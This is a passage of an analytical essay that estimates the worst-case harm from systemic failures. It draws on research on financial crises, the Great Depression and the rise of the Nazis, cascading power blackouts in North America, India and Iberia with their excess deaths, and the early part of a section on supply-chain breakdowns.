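To measure the aftermath of financial crises, Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, scored financial distress in 24 countries from 0 to 15 rather than sorting years into "crisis" and "no crisis". They read the OECD's twice-yearly reports on each country from 1967 to 2012 for signs that it had become more costly for banks to fund themselves and lend. Sweden in early 1993 counts as a moderate crisis, with banks' capital eroding quickly, and Japan in late 1998 as an extreme one.

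After a typical crisis, GDP fell by about 6% at its lowest, and the decline persisted. The estimate is fragile. A method that gives less weight to countries with volatile output reduces it to 4%, and dropping Greece alone lowers it by more than a percentage point. Outcomes also varied widely. GDP stayed close to its earlier path after Norway's crisis in the early 1990s but fell far below it after Turkey's a decade later. Differences in the severity and duration of the distress account for between a third and half of the variation that a simple forecast misses.

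Estimated output losses are larger for an extreme crisis. Barnichon and colleagues applied Romer and Romer's method to American data alone and found that GDP was 4.5 points lower five years after a moderate crisis. In 2008 the United States scored 14 on Romer and Romer's distress scale, about twice the score of a moderate crisis, so Barnichon and colleagues doubled the estimate to 9 points. That estimate is a correlation, because the OECD reports used to score distress don't separate distress that caused a recession from distress that a recession caused. Their causal estimate is 7 points.

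The doubling assumes that damage grows in proportion to distress. Romer and Romer checked whether extreme distress does disproportionate harm and found little sign of it. Like Barnichon and colleagues' model, their results also show no sign of a level at which the damage stops growing. But Romer and Romer found only a handful of major and extreme crises, so the data are sparsest in the range that matters most for an upper bound.

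How permanent the losses look depends on whether the sample includes 2008. *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, an earlier version of Romer and Romer's study, used forty years of data from 24 countries, ending in 2007, and described the declines in output as "often temporary". The later version added five years of data and described the declines as "persistent", so the original forty years had not been enough to settle the question.

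The state of a country's finances also matters. *Why Some Times Are Different* (Romer and Romer, 2017) finds that output falls by less than 1% after a crisis if the country starts with low debt and interest rates it can still cut, but by almost 10% if it has neither advantage. *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Romer and Romer, 2019) attributes the weak response of indebted governments partly to trouble borrowing, but more to the choices of policymakers at home and abroad. If so, a similar shock could do far more damage in a country that can't respond or chooses not to.

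### Crises missing from the data

Because Laeven and Valencia define a crisis partly by the government's response, their list leaves out some shocks that governments handled well. For example, the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse do not count as systemic crises because the authorities acted before the trouble could spread. Romer and Romer's scores can leave out similar shocks, because a quick rescue can keep distress from appearing in the OECD's reports. Average losses in these data are therefore probably higher than the average loss from all serious banking trouble.

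A different bias matters more for an upper bound. Nearly all the recorded losses happened despite some kind of rescue, and large-scale emergency lending is common throughout the list. We can therefore learn little from the data about how bad a modern crisis would be if nobody stepped in.

Older crises offer a partial check, since governments did much less for banks in the nineteenth century. Reinhart and Rogoff's appendix includes 26 crises that began between 1857 and 1908. On average, income per head fell by 8.4% and took 6.8 years to recover, milder than the average for all 100 crises. This gives some support to the bounding argument, because it suggests that modern rescues are not the only thing that has limited losses. But if Laeven and Valencia are right that deeper financial systems make crises more costly, a present-day economy without rescues might do worse than one did in 1890.

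Some of the worst crises have no estimate of output loss. Laeven and Valencia give none for nearly 20 of their crises, mostly in countries that were moving from communism to a market economy, where a pre-crisis trend would mean little. Some of those economies shrank for years. The longest recession that Howard and colleagues record is post-Soviet Russia's, at almost six years. The crises without estimates also include those in Liberia and Bosnia in the early 1990s, when both countries were at war. Kuwait's 143% is the largest loss that Laeven and Valencia could measure, but larger losses may have occurred.

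All these figures are also for single countries, and a country in crisis can usually export to others that are doing better. Strong foreign demand sped up many recoveries in poorer countries before 2008. No country could count on that help in a crisis that hit every large economy equally hard, so the world may take longer to recover than individual countries have.

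## The Great Depression as the worst case on record

The Great Depression is the closest recorded example of a crisis that hit every large economy at once. World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. Reinhart and Reinhart's *After the Fall* compares income per head in 21 now-rich countries in each year from 1930 to 1939 with its 1929 level. Income was below that level in about half of these 210 cases, by as much as 35%. In the decade after the 1973 oil shock, income was below its 1973 level in less than 6% of cases.

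The Great Depression is the worst case on record because so many countries were in trouble at the same time. Some individual countries have had worse slumps than the American one. Reinhart and Rogoff rank 100 banking crises by adding the percentage fall in income per head to the number of years it took to recover, and the American Depression comes 14th. But five of the thirteen crises above it began between 1926 and 1931, in Chile, Spain, Uruguay, Mexico and India.

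### How deep it was and how long it lasted

| Measure | Worst point | Return to its pre-slump level |
|---|---|---|
| US output | 26% down (1933) | 1936 |
| US income per head | 29% down (1933) | 1939 |
| US unemployment | about 25% (1933) | 1943 |
| German income per head | 18% down (1932) | 1935 |
| German unemployment | about a third of the workforce (1932–33) | 1936 |
| Volume of world trade | more than a quarter down (1932) | nearly there in 1937 |

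American output recovered three years before income per head did, partly because the population had grown and partly because a second recession in 1937–38 interrupted the recovery. Unemployment took even longer to recover, returning to its 1929 rate of about 3% only when the country was at war. These figures count people on government work schemes as unemployed. Counting them as employed lowers peak unemployment to about 23%, in 1932, and makes the recovery only a year earlier. About 9,000 of the country's roughly 25,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933.

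Germany's slump began a year earlier, in 1928. Real income per head fell by less than 20%. Some accounts say that GDP fell by almost 40%, probably because they include the fall in prices. Industrial output fell by 40%, and by 1933 exports had lost more than 60% of their 1929 value. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds, also in large part because prices collapsed.

The cumulative loss of output in the Depression can be compared with losses in banking crises since 1970. American output fell by 8.5% in 1930, 6.4% in 1931, 12.9% in 1932 and 1.2% in 1933. If it would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, the shortfalls over those four years add up to about 97% of a year's output. By the same kind of measure, Ireland's loss after 2008 was slightly larger than the American loss, and Kuwait's after 1982 was about 1.5 times as large. But most of the American loss came after 1933. By 1939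 the shortfalls add up to about 227% of a year's output, or 184% if the trend is 2%.

### Bank panics and the supply of money

The United States was already in recession when bank depositors began to panic in late 1930. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the panics turned the recession into a depression by shrinking the money supply, the cash and bank deposits that people can spend.

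Suppose the public holds 10 in cash and 100 in deposits, and banks keep 10 in reserve. The central bank has therefore issued 20, and the money supply is 110. Then some banks fail. People now want 20 in cash for every 100 they keep on deposit, and the surviving banks want 15 in reserve for every 100. The same 20 from the central bank can support only about 57 in deposits and 11 in cash, so the money supply falls 38%, to about 69. Banks cause this fall by calling in loans and selling assets, though each is only trying to stay safe.

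The American money supply fell by more than a third. Friedman and Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve, which could have supplied the extra cash and reserves that the public and banks wanted by buying government bonds. Other economists, notably Peter Temin, have replied that the money supply at first shrank mostly because people were spending and borrowing less. This objection is reasonable for 1930, but the later waves of bank runs are harder to explain this way.

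### The loss of bank lending

Bernanke proposed a second channel in a 1983 paper, *Nonmonetary Effects of the Financial Crisis in the Propagation of the Great Depression*. When banks failed, their knowledge of borrowers was lost, so credit was scarce no matter how much money was in circulation. He found that the fall in the money supply explained only part of the fall in American output, and that bank and business failures helped explain the rest.

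Better evidence has since come from Germany, where researchers can see which companies lost their bank. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) studied the collapse of Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank. Foreign depositors grew nervous in May 1931, when the Austrian bank Creditanstalt failed. Danatbank then turned out to have lent the equivalent of 80% of its capital to Nordwolle, a textile firm whose managers had hidden huge losses in a Dutch shell company. Danatbank failed in July, customers rushed to withdraw their money from the other banks, and the banks stayed shut for three weeks.

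Companies that used Danatbank had no more debt before the crisis than those that used the other large banks. But between 1929 and 1934, they cut their payrolls by about 23 percentage points more than other companies in the same industry. The average cut was 19.5%. Only 27 of the 386 companies in this comparison used Danatbank, so the estimate is imprecise. It may also be too low, because companies that went bankrupt before 1934 aren't in the data.

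### Debt and falling prices

Irving Fisher described a third mechanism in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). People with too much debt sell what they own to repay it. When many of them sell at once, prices fall, and each remaining dollar of debt becomes harder to repay because a dollar now buys more, so they have to sell again. Fisher estimated that by early 1933 Americans had paid off or defaulted on about 20% of their debts, while the dollar had gained about 75% in value. The real burden of debt was therefore 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 times what it had been.

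Fisher used wholesale prices, which fell much further than consumer prices. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, and by that measure the debt burden rose by only about 7%. But people repay debts out of income, and American national income in dollars fell by about 45%. Relative to income, 80% of the old debt was again about 1.45 times the old burden. This supports Fisher's conclusion, though his choice of wholesale prices is harder to defend.

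### Gold as the link between countries

Barry Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that so many countries fell into depression together because of the gold standard. Under it, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. A country losing gold had to raise interest rates to attract it back, even in a recession, but a country gaining gold faced no similar pressure to cut them. The United States and France held more than half of the world's monetary gold and made little use of it. A slump in one country therefore forced others to tighten credit.

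The same promise made it hard to rescue banks. Germany's central bank had too little gold and foreign currency to lend freely to Danatbank. France might have helped, but the two countries were in dispute over war reparations and Germany's planned customs union with Austria. American banks were failing in large numbers in October 1931, but the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 1.5% to 3.5% that month to stop gold from leaving after Britain abandoned the gold standard.

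Ben Bernanke and Harold James compared 24 countries in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (1991). Countries that stayed on gold had deeper slumps than those that left early, and those with banking panics did worse still. Denmark and Finland, for example, both left gold in the autumn of 1931. In Reinhart and Rogoff's figures, Denmark's income per head fell by 3.5% and recovered in three years, and Finland's fell by 6.1% and recovered in five. Belgium stayed on gold until 1935, and its income per head fell by 10.4% and took 11 years to recover. France stayed until 1936, and its income per head fell by 15.9% and took 10 years to recover.

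### What nobody intended and what governments got wrong

The bank runs, forced sales and shrinking money supply were emergent. Depositors, banks and debtors were protecting themselves, and none of them could have caused or stopped the collapse alone. The international tightening was partly emergent too, because each central bank guarded its own gold and together they reduced credit worldwide. But a government could leave the gold standard, and those that did so early seem to have done better.

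Other parts were policy errors. The Federal Reserve let the banks fail. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, and other countries retaliated. In Germany, Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut wages and benefits by decree. He did this partly to make German suffering visible abroad, hoping that sympathy would end reparations. Historians dispute how much choice he had, since no German government could borrow on international markets after 1930.

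Historians also disagree about what caused the German banking crisis. Some blame reckless lending by banks that thought themselves too big to fail. Karl Hardach thought that foreigners would have pulled their money out however careful the banks had been. Thomas Ferguson and Peter Temin blame the German government, whose attempt to renegotiate reparations frightened foreign lenders. Doerr and colleagues found no evidence that Danatbank, the bank at the centre of the crisis, had lower lending standards than the other large banks. This counts against the reckless lending explanation, at least for Danatbank.

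If these errors caused most of the Depression's damage, then an emergent failure met by a competent response should do much less harm, and central banks did respond very differently in 2008. But the people who made the errors were mostly following the accepted wisdom of their time, so an upper bound on harm has to cover the case in which the accepted wisdom is wrong again.

### From failed banks to Nazi votes

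By the usual measure, the time income per head takes to return to its peak, Germany recovered in seven years, three years sooner than the United States. Reinhart and Rogoff rank its crisis 28th. By the time income recovered, Germany had been a dictatorship for two years. The Nazi party won 2.8% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.4% in July 1932, when it became the largest party in parliament.

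Doerr and colleagues tested whether the banking crisis contributed to this rise. They used records of 5,610 companies and the banks that paid out their dividends to work out how much each of 209 cities depended on Danatbank. They counted a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or if firms linked to the bank held an above-average share of local company assets. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote share rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in others in the same region with a similar population. Exposed cities had not leaned towards the Nazis in earlier elections, and their unemployment had not risen faster than elsewhere before the bank failed.

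Lost income explains little of this difference. City incomes fell by 14.4% on average and by a further 7.8 points in cities exposed to Danatbank, but accounting for income lowers the estimated effect on the Nazi vote only from 2.9 points to 2.7. Dresdner Bank also failed in 1931 and did as much damage to local incomes, yet its presence had no effect on the Nazi vote. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda made him a symbol of the crisis. In cities where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi vote, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere.

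The local effect is much too small to explain the Nazis' success. About 46% of the cities were exposed, so an effect of 2.9 points in those cities accounts for only 1.3 points of the average gain of 17. Without it, the Nazis would still have been the largest party. But comparing cities can only detect differences between them. If the crisis also turned voters against the republic everywhere, as Nazi newspapers said at the time, the full effect was larger, and this method can't measure it.

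*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines how Brüning's tax rises and spending cuts related to the Nazi vote in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. It reports effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely places and elections typically differ. In a comparison that follows each of about a hundred cities over time, spending that was one standard deviation lower went with a Nazi vote that was 0.42 standard deviations higher (plausible range 0.15 to 0.68). Cuts to health and housing mattered most, possibly because of the deaths that followed.

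Economic collapse might have caused both a city's spending cuts and its vote. To account for this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues use only the part of the cuts that came from a city's earlier reliance on central government money, and the effect becomes slightly larger. They also compare neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different state budgets, and find an effect of 0.28.

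The results for taxes are weaker. Districts where the average wage tax rose more did not swing further to the Nazis between 1930 and the two elections of 1932. The effect appears only with the March 1933 election, which took place amid violence and intimidation. The party's first big gain is also harder to explain by austerity, because it came in September 1930, two months after the first austerity decree. Austerity probably helped the Nazis, but they were already growing quickly before most of it took effect.

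### Whether the war belongs in the total

Doerr and colleagues link the Nazis' rise to power with genocide, the Second World War and more than 60 million casualties. If the Depression caused even a small part of this, lost output was a minor part of the harm it did.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Depression caused the war. American unemployment was also very high, but American democracy survived. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke examined 171 elections in 28 countries and found that long slumps helped the far right, but mostly in countries that had little experience of democracy, had lost the First World War or already had a far-right party in parliament. Germany fitted this description well, and it also had resentment over reparations and a long history of anti-Semitism. The Dresdner Bank result suggests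 that economic damage without a scapegoat would have won the Nazis fewer votes.

President Hindenburg, not the voters, put Hitler in office. Hindenburg made him chancellor in January 1933, even though the Nazi vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932 as Brüning's successor eased austerity and the economy began to improve. A different decision might have kept Hitler out for good. The war in Europe began more than six years later, when German incomes had long since recovered, and it depended on Hitler's aims and on the failure of other governments to stop him. Fascists had ruled Italy since 1922, and Japan, where the Depression was fairly mild, had its own reasons for expanding into China.

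These arguments show that the Depression was not sufficient for the war, but it may still have been necessary. Few historians doubt that the Depression helped the party, and it is hard to see how a party with 2.8% of the vote could have taken over Germany in less than five years without a slump on this scale. The causal link to the Depression becomes less certain with each step from the election results to the war.

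Economic statistics do not determine how much of the harm that follows a crisis should be counted as part of it. Reinhart and Rogoff's entry for Spain, which they label "Civil War", shows income falling by 35% and taking 26 years to recover. It includes the war because the war came before Spain had recovered from its 1931 crisis. Their entry for Germany stops in 1935, so it includes none of the destruction of the 1940s. This difference results from a rule about when a slump ends and is not evidence of what caused either war.

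In output alone, the United States lost about two years' production over a decade during the Depression, and world output was down about 15% at its lowest. Including the political consequences requires a judgement about how much the Depression raised the probability of the Second World War. If the increase was 10 percentage points, the expected toll is 6 million casualties. If it was 1 point, the expected toll is 600,000.

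A share of this kind is the right way to estimate the Depression's average harm, but an upper bound has to cover the worst that can follow from a crisis. If a depression can lead to a world war, even with a low probability, then a bound that includes political consequences must be at least as high as the Second World War's full toll of more than 60 million deaths. A defender of the bounding argument who wants a lower bound would have to leave out political consequences or show that a depression could not lead to such a war again.

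## Cascading blackouts and the time it takes to restore power

Unlike a depression, a blackout has a limit on how many people it can affect, because it cannot spread beyond the connected grid. That limit is very high, since one grid covers most of continental Europe and another covers about two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada. The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all of mainland Spain and Portugal within about 90 seconds, but the rest of the European grid stayed up. Operators restored the Portuguese grid after about 12 hours and the Spanish grid after about 16. The length of an outage has no comparable limit, and much of the harm depends on it.

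### How a local fault spreads

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to generate it at almost the moment customers use it. Electricity flows along every available path at once, and operators can't easily steer it down a particular line. When a line fails, its power therefore shifts to other lines immediately.

Suppose three identical lines each bring 60 units of power into a city, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. If a second fails before operators cut demand, the last line would have to carry 180, so it disconnects too. Operators try to run a grid so it can survive the loss of any single line or generator, and large blackouts often start when several are already out of service.

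Protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, can make the problem worse. A common type divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops and the relay disconnects the line. Heavy demand has a similar but weaker effect. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, the ratio drops by 40%, which may be enough for the relay to disconnect a line that has no fault.

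A cascading blackout hit North America on 14 August 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Lines in Ohio had been failing since 15:05, some after touching overgrown trees. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another line, which was overloaded but had no short circuit. Few other lines failed in the next three minutes. Then the last routes into northern Ohio from the south and west disconnected. Power surged the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, where relays disconnected more lines. By 16:13, over 508 generating units had stopped and tens of millions of people had no power.

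A cascade can also break a grid into electrical islands, areas with no connection to the rest. If an island has too little generation, its generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below the normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Automatic load shedding then cuts off blocks of customers to bring demand back down to supply. If it cuts off too few, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse.

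Northern India's grid collapsed this way on 30 July 2012. The official Enquiry Committee (2012) found that at 02:33 a relay disconnected the only main line then working between the western and northern grids, although the line had no fault and was within its heat limit. Within four seconds the north had also lost nearly all its other links, and with them about 5,800 megawatts (MW) of imports. Two load-shedding schemes could nominally have cut about 4,000 MW and 6,000 MW of demand, but they cut far too little.

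Operators restored the north that afternoon. At 13:00 the next day a relay disconnected the same line under similar conditions, and this time the eastern and north-eastern grids collapsed as well. The first blackout had lasted less than 14 hours, but operators had restored power without fixing the weakness that caused it. A short recovery time can therefore be weak evidence that a system is ready for another shock.

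Disconnections can also stop a cascade. In 2003 the blackout stopped spreading once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and shed load quickly. The affected area normally used about 10% of the eastern grid's power. The Task Force adds that disturbances weaken with distance and that dense, high-voltage networks absorb them better. These effects are physical reasons to expect a limit, as the bounding argument requires, but they work only if the more distant parts of the grid are operating normally when the disturbance reaches them.

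### The voltage cascade of 2025

During the blackout in Spain, the voltage was too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), describes the event as the first of its kind.

Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and other equipment without doing useful work. Plants can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing some. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none once it disconnected.

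In an overload cascade, each line that disconnects leaves more power for the others to carry. In Spain, each plant that disconnected left less equipment to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence. From 12:32:00 the voltage rose as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected.

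The grids collapsed after losing a little over 2,500 MW of generation. Spain and Portugal were together using about 31,500 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation, so a loss equal to about 8% of demand was enough to bring down the whole system.

The grid had very little safety margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Operators had to switch on by hand the equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, and about 42% of its capacity was disconnected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). They had also just calmed power swings across the European grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage.

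Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on lines, which may have pushed the voltage higher. This is evidence against the premise that what limited the damage in past crises would limit it again, since a defence that works against one type of cascade can be useless against another. Blackouts caused by excess voltage may not be rare. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a later ENTSO-E investigation also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to excess voltage.

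### Black start

Most power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, the grid can't supply it. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start. It begins at a few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric dams, which need very little power to start.

Operators use the first station to send power to a larger one. They then reconnect customers in small blocks, because demand has to match generation at every step. This creates separate powered areas, called islands. Once several islands are stable, operators match their voltage and frequency and join them together. If an island takes on too much demand at once, it can collapse, and the operators have to start again.

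Importing power from a neighbour is faster. Spain restored a line to France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and a connection to Morocco at 13:04, according to PAC World. By 15:30 it also had eight black-start islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Black-start attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring parts of Spain.

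Spain is Portugal's only neighbour on the grid. Portugal's two black-start stations started only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed, according to ENTSO-E (2025). A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. In both countries, phone failures at some generators and local network companies hampered operators, and solar plants they could not control destabilised the isolated sections of grid they were restarting. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 the next day (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

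India restored power using the same two methods. Several hydroelectric dams started without outside power, and neighbouring grids that had survived sent power to start the coal plants, according to the *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012), which the country's grid operator wrote for its regulator. But the Enquiry Committee thought some generating units took much too long to restart even after this power reached them.

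A blackout across the whole European grid would leave much less outside help, so restoring power would probably take longer than it did in Spain, though it is hard to know how much longer.

These restorations took hours or days rather than months mainly because the equipment still worked. The relays that spread the blackouts had also disconnected lines and generators before extreme currents and voltages could wreck them. Operators can put an undamaged transformer back into service quickly once they have power. Manufacturers usually build large replacement transformers to order, which can take more than a year. If enough transformers are wrecked or enough lines have fallen, even a perfect black-start plan can't restore power until crews make repairs.

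### The three blackouts compared

| | North America, 2003 | India, 31 July 2012 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the affected area | about 50 million | about 620 million, roughly half of them with electricity beforehand | more than 50 million |
| Demand cut off | 61,800 MW | about 48,000 MW | about 31,500 MW |
| Time to collapse | about 7 minutes | about 80–90 seconds | about 90 seconds |
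| Time to restore power | up to 4 days in parts of the US; more than a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | about 8.5 hours | about 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| Estimated cost | $4–10 billion in the US | outside the inquiry's remit | €1.6 billion |
| Estimated excess deaths | about 90 in New York City | outside the inquiry's remit | 167 in Spain over three days; no clear excess over seven |

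The number of people affected by the blackout in India is uncertain. *A Worrisome Blackout in India* (Narayan, 2012) puts it above 700 million. Either figure makes this by far the largest of the three blackouts, but many of those people already had no electricity.

The length of a collapse depends on when the count starts. The seven-minute figure for North America is counted from the line failure that set off the fast phase, but Ohio's lines had been failing for an hour by then, so operators had some time to act. The Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

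Blackouts cost little compared with banking crises. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated 0.03% to 0.09% of that year's GDP. Canadian GDP was 0.7% lower in August 2003, which is about 0.06% of a year's output. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites a cost estimate of €1.6 billion from CEOE, a Spanish employers' organisation. That is about 0.1% of Spain's annual GDP, less than a three-hundredth of the median loss in a rich country's banking crisis.

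An hour without power does far more damage than an hour of recession, but blackouts have so far cost less than banking crises because operators ended them quickly. To match that median loss of 31.75% of a year's output, a national outage would have to halve production for nearly eight months.

### Counting the deaths

Only a few deaths during a blackout are obviously linked to it. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites seven confirmed deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight came from carbon monoxide or fires, after people turned to other sources of light and power. Estimates of excess deaths can also capture deaths with a less obvious link to the blackout.

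Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated the excess deaths from the 2003 blackout in New York City, using death records from 1987 to 2005 and allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% (plausible range 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for a total of about 90 excess deaths. A count of accidental deaths alone would have missed most of them.

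Several things could explain the deaths from disease. Temperatures that day were above 32°C. Lifts stopped, and so did the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* adds slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the physical strain of managing without lifts and the subway.

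Konstantinoudis and Riou tested three statistical models on earlier weeks in Spain and Portugal, chose the one that predicted deaths best, and used it to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout.

| Period | Excess deaths in Spain (95% interval) | Excess deaths in Portugal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| Three days | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
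| Seven days | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

Only the three-day estimate for Spain is clearly above zero. Women aged 85 and over account for 98 of the 167 deaths. Many people of that age depend on care homes, visiting nurses or electrical medical equipment.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Spanish study, gave a more cautious estimate of 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range of −35 to 330. That excess ranked twelfth among the 162 three-day periods in the same weeks of six years. About one period in fourteen was at least as bad, so chance is a reasonable alternative explanation. The two studies counted largely the same deaths, so their similar estimates don't independently confirm each other.

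The size of the increase is also unclear. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate it at 2.4%, but García-García and colleagues expected 3,483 deaths in Spain over the three days, which would make an increase of 167 nearly 5%.

### Displaced deaths

The seven-day estimate is lower than the three-day one, possibly because the blackout displaced some deaths, meaning that they happened a little earlier than they otherwise would have, usually because the person was already very frail. Suppose a region expects 100 deaths a day. A blackout raises this to 112 for three days, and then only 91 people die each day for the next four days, because some who would have died then are already dead. The three-day excess is 36 deaths, but the seven-day excess is zero because the total for the week is still the expected 700.

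In Spain, deaths fell below the expected number after 30 April, which fits this explanation. But the range for excess deaths over seven days runs from −202 to 319, so the blackout may have brought all 167 deaths forward by only a few days, or all 167 people may have lost years of life. A longer window includes more days on which the blackout had little effect, and ordinary variation in deaths on those days can hide an excess of this size.

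The New York blackout seems to have killed people who would otherwise have lived more than a few days longer. Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly higher through the rest of August, whereas it would have fallen if the blackout had only hastened deaths by a few days.

Evidence from Florida also suggests that harm can continue after the first week. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) reports that after Hurricane Irma in 2017, deaths in nursing homes that lost power were roughly 25% higher over seven days than in homes that kept it, and about 10% higher over thirty days. The thirty-day increase represents more extra deaths. If deaths normally occur at a constant daily rate, 25% more over seven days adds 1.75 days' worth of deaths, while 10% more over thirty days adds 3 days' worth.

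### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed much of its grid. The damage came from outside, so this was not an emergent failure, but it shows what happens when repairs take months. The whole island lost power, and crews took about 11 months to reconnect the last homes. The island's power company was already bankrupt and its equipment was in poor condition, which slowed the work.

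In a 2018 Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households in Puerto Rico, Nishant Kishore and colleagues found that the average household went 84 days without electricity between Hurricane Maria and the end of 2017. For about 3.3 million people, that is roughly 280 million person-days without power. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off about 55 million people for around ten hours, or 23 million person-days. Puerto Rico's outage was about twelve times as large by this measure.

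The official death toll was at first 64. Kishore and colleagues used a survey to estimate 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, but the range was very wide (793 to 8,498) because the survey recorded few deaths. A team at George Washington University used death records and estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018 (2,658 to 3,290). This estimate is better because its range is much narrower and it accounts for the many people who left the island.

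That is about 900 deaths per million people, compared with 11 per million in New York in 2003 and 3 per million in Spain in 2025. The hurricane also wrecked homes, blocked roads and cut off water, so the outage didn't cause all of these deaths. But even if it caused only a tenth of them, the death rate from the outage would still be more than 20 times Spain's.

Long outages cause kinds of harm that don't show up in short ones. Hospitals and care homes can run on generators for a day, but over months they need steady deliveries of fuel and the generators break down. Patients can postpone dialysis briefly, but not for weeks. Households in the Harvard survey attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Excess deaths also continued for months, and in the poorest areas they had not ended by the close of the George Washington study period, so deaths that would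 have happened a few days or weeks later anyway can't explain the excess.

It is uncertain whether a cascade could cause an outage this long without a storm or an attack. Protective devices would have to fail to disconnect enough equipment in time, or repeated black-start attempts would have to fail until backup batteries and fuel ran out. Neither happened in 2003, 2012 or 2025, although operators in Texas feared an outage of weeks or longer when their grid nearly collapsed in February 2021. An upper bound on the harm from a blackout has to include a limit on repair time, which can't be inferred from the 2003, 2012 and 2025 blackouts because those grids restarted with their equipment mostly intact.

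## Supply-chain breakdowns from the 2011 disasters to the chip shortages

One missing part can idle a factory for weeks, even when all its equipment is intact. In May 2011, two months after an earthquake and tsunami hit north-east Japan, Japanese carmakers' plants in North America were producing almost 60% less than normal. The plants were undamaged but could not get enough parts from Japan.

### How a stoppage spreads

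When a supplier stops, its customers can keep working only until their stocks run out. Other suppliers also lose orders, because a factory that lacks one part has no use for the rest. When floods in Thailand caused a shortage of hard disks in late 2011, computer makers bought fewer processors from Intel, the trade magazine TWICE reported.

The damage depends heavily on how easily a factory can replace the missing part, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose imported parts make up 22% of a factory's costs, half of them fail to arrive, and the factory has its usual amount of everything else. At an elasticity of zero, the factory must use its inputs in fixed proportions, so output falls by 50%. Output falls by 31% at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 14% at an elasticity of 1.

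Stocks of parts give manufacturers time to find a replacement when supplies stop. Computer makers usually held four to six weeks' supply of hard disks, according to the UN trade body UNCTAD, but factories close to their suppliers often kept very little because deliveries were quick and holding stock costs money.

The risk is hard to see when a company doesn't know that its suppliers share a supplier. A carmaker that buys the same part from two companies can still lose both sources in one flood if both companies get a component from the same factory. After the Thai floods, Toyota asked roughly 500 suppliers where they got their own parts. Only about half replied, and their answers revealed 300 production sites that might be vulnerable.

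### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

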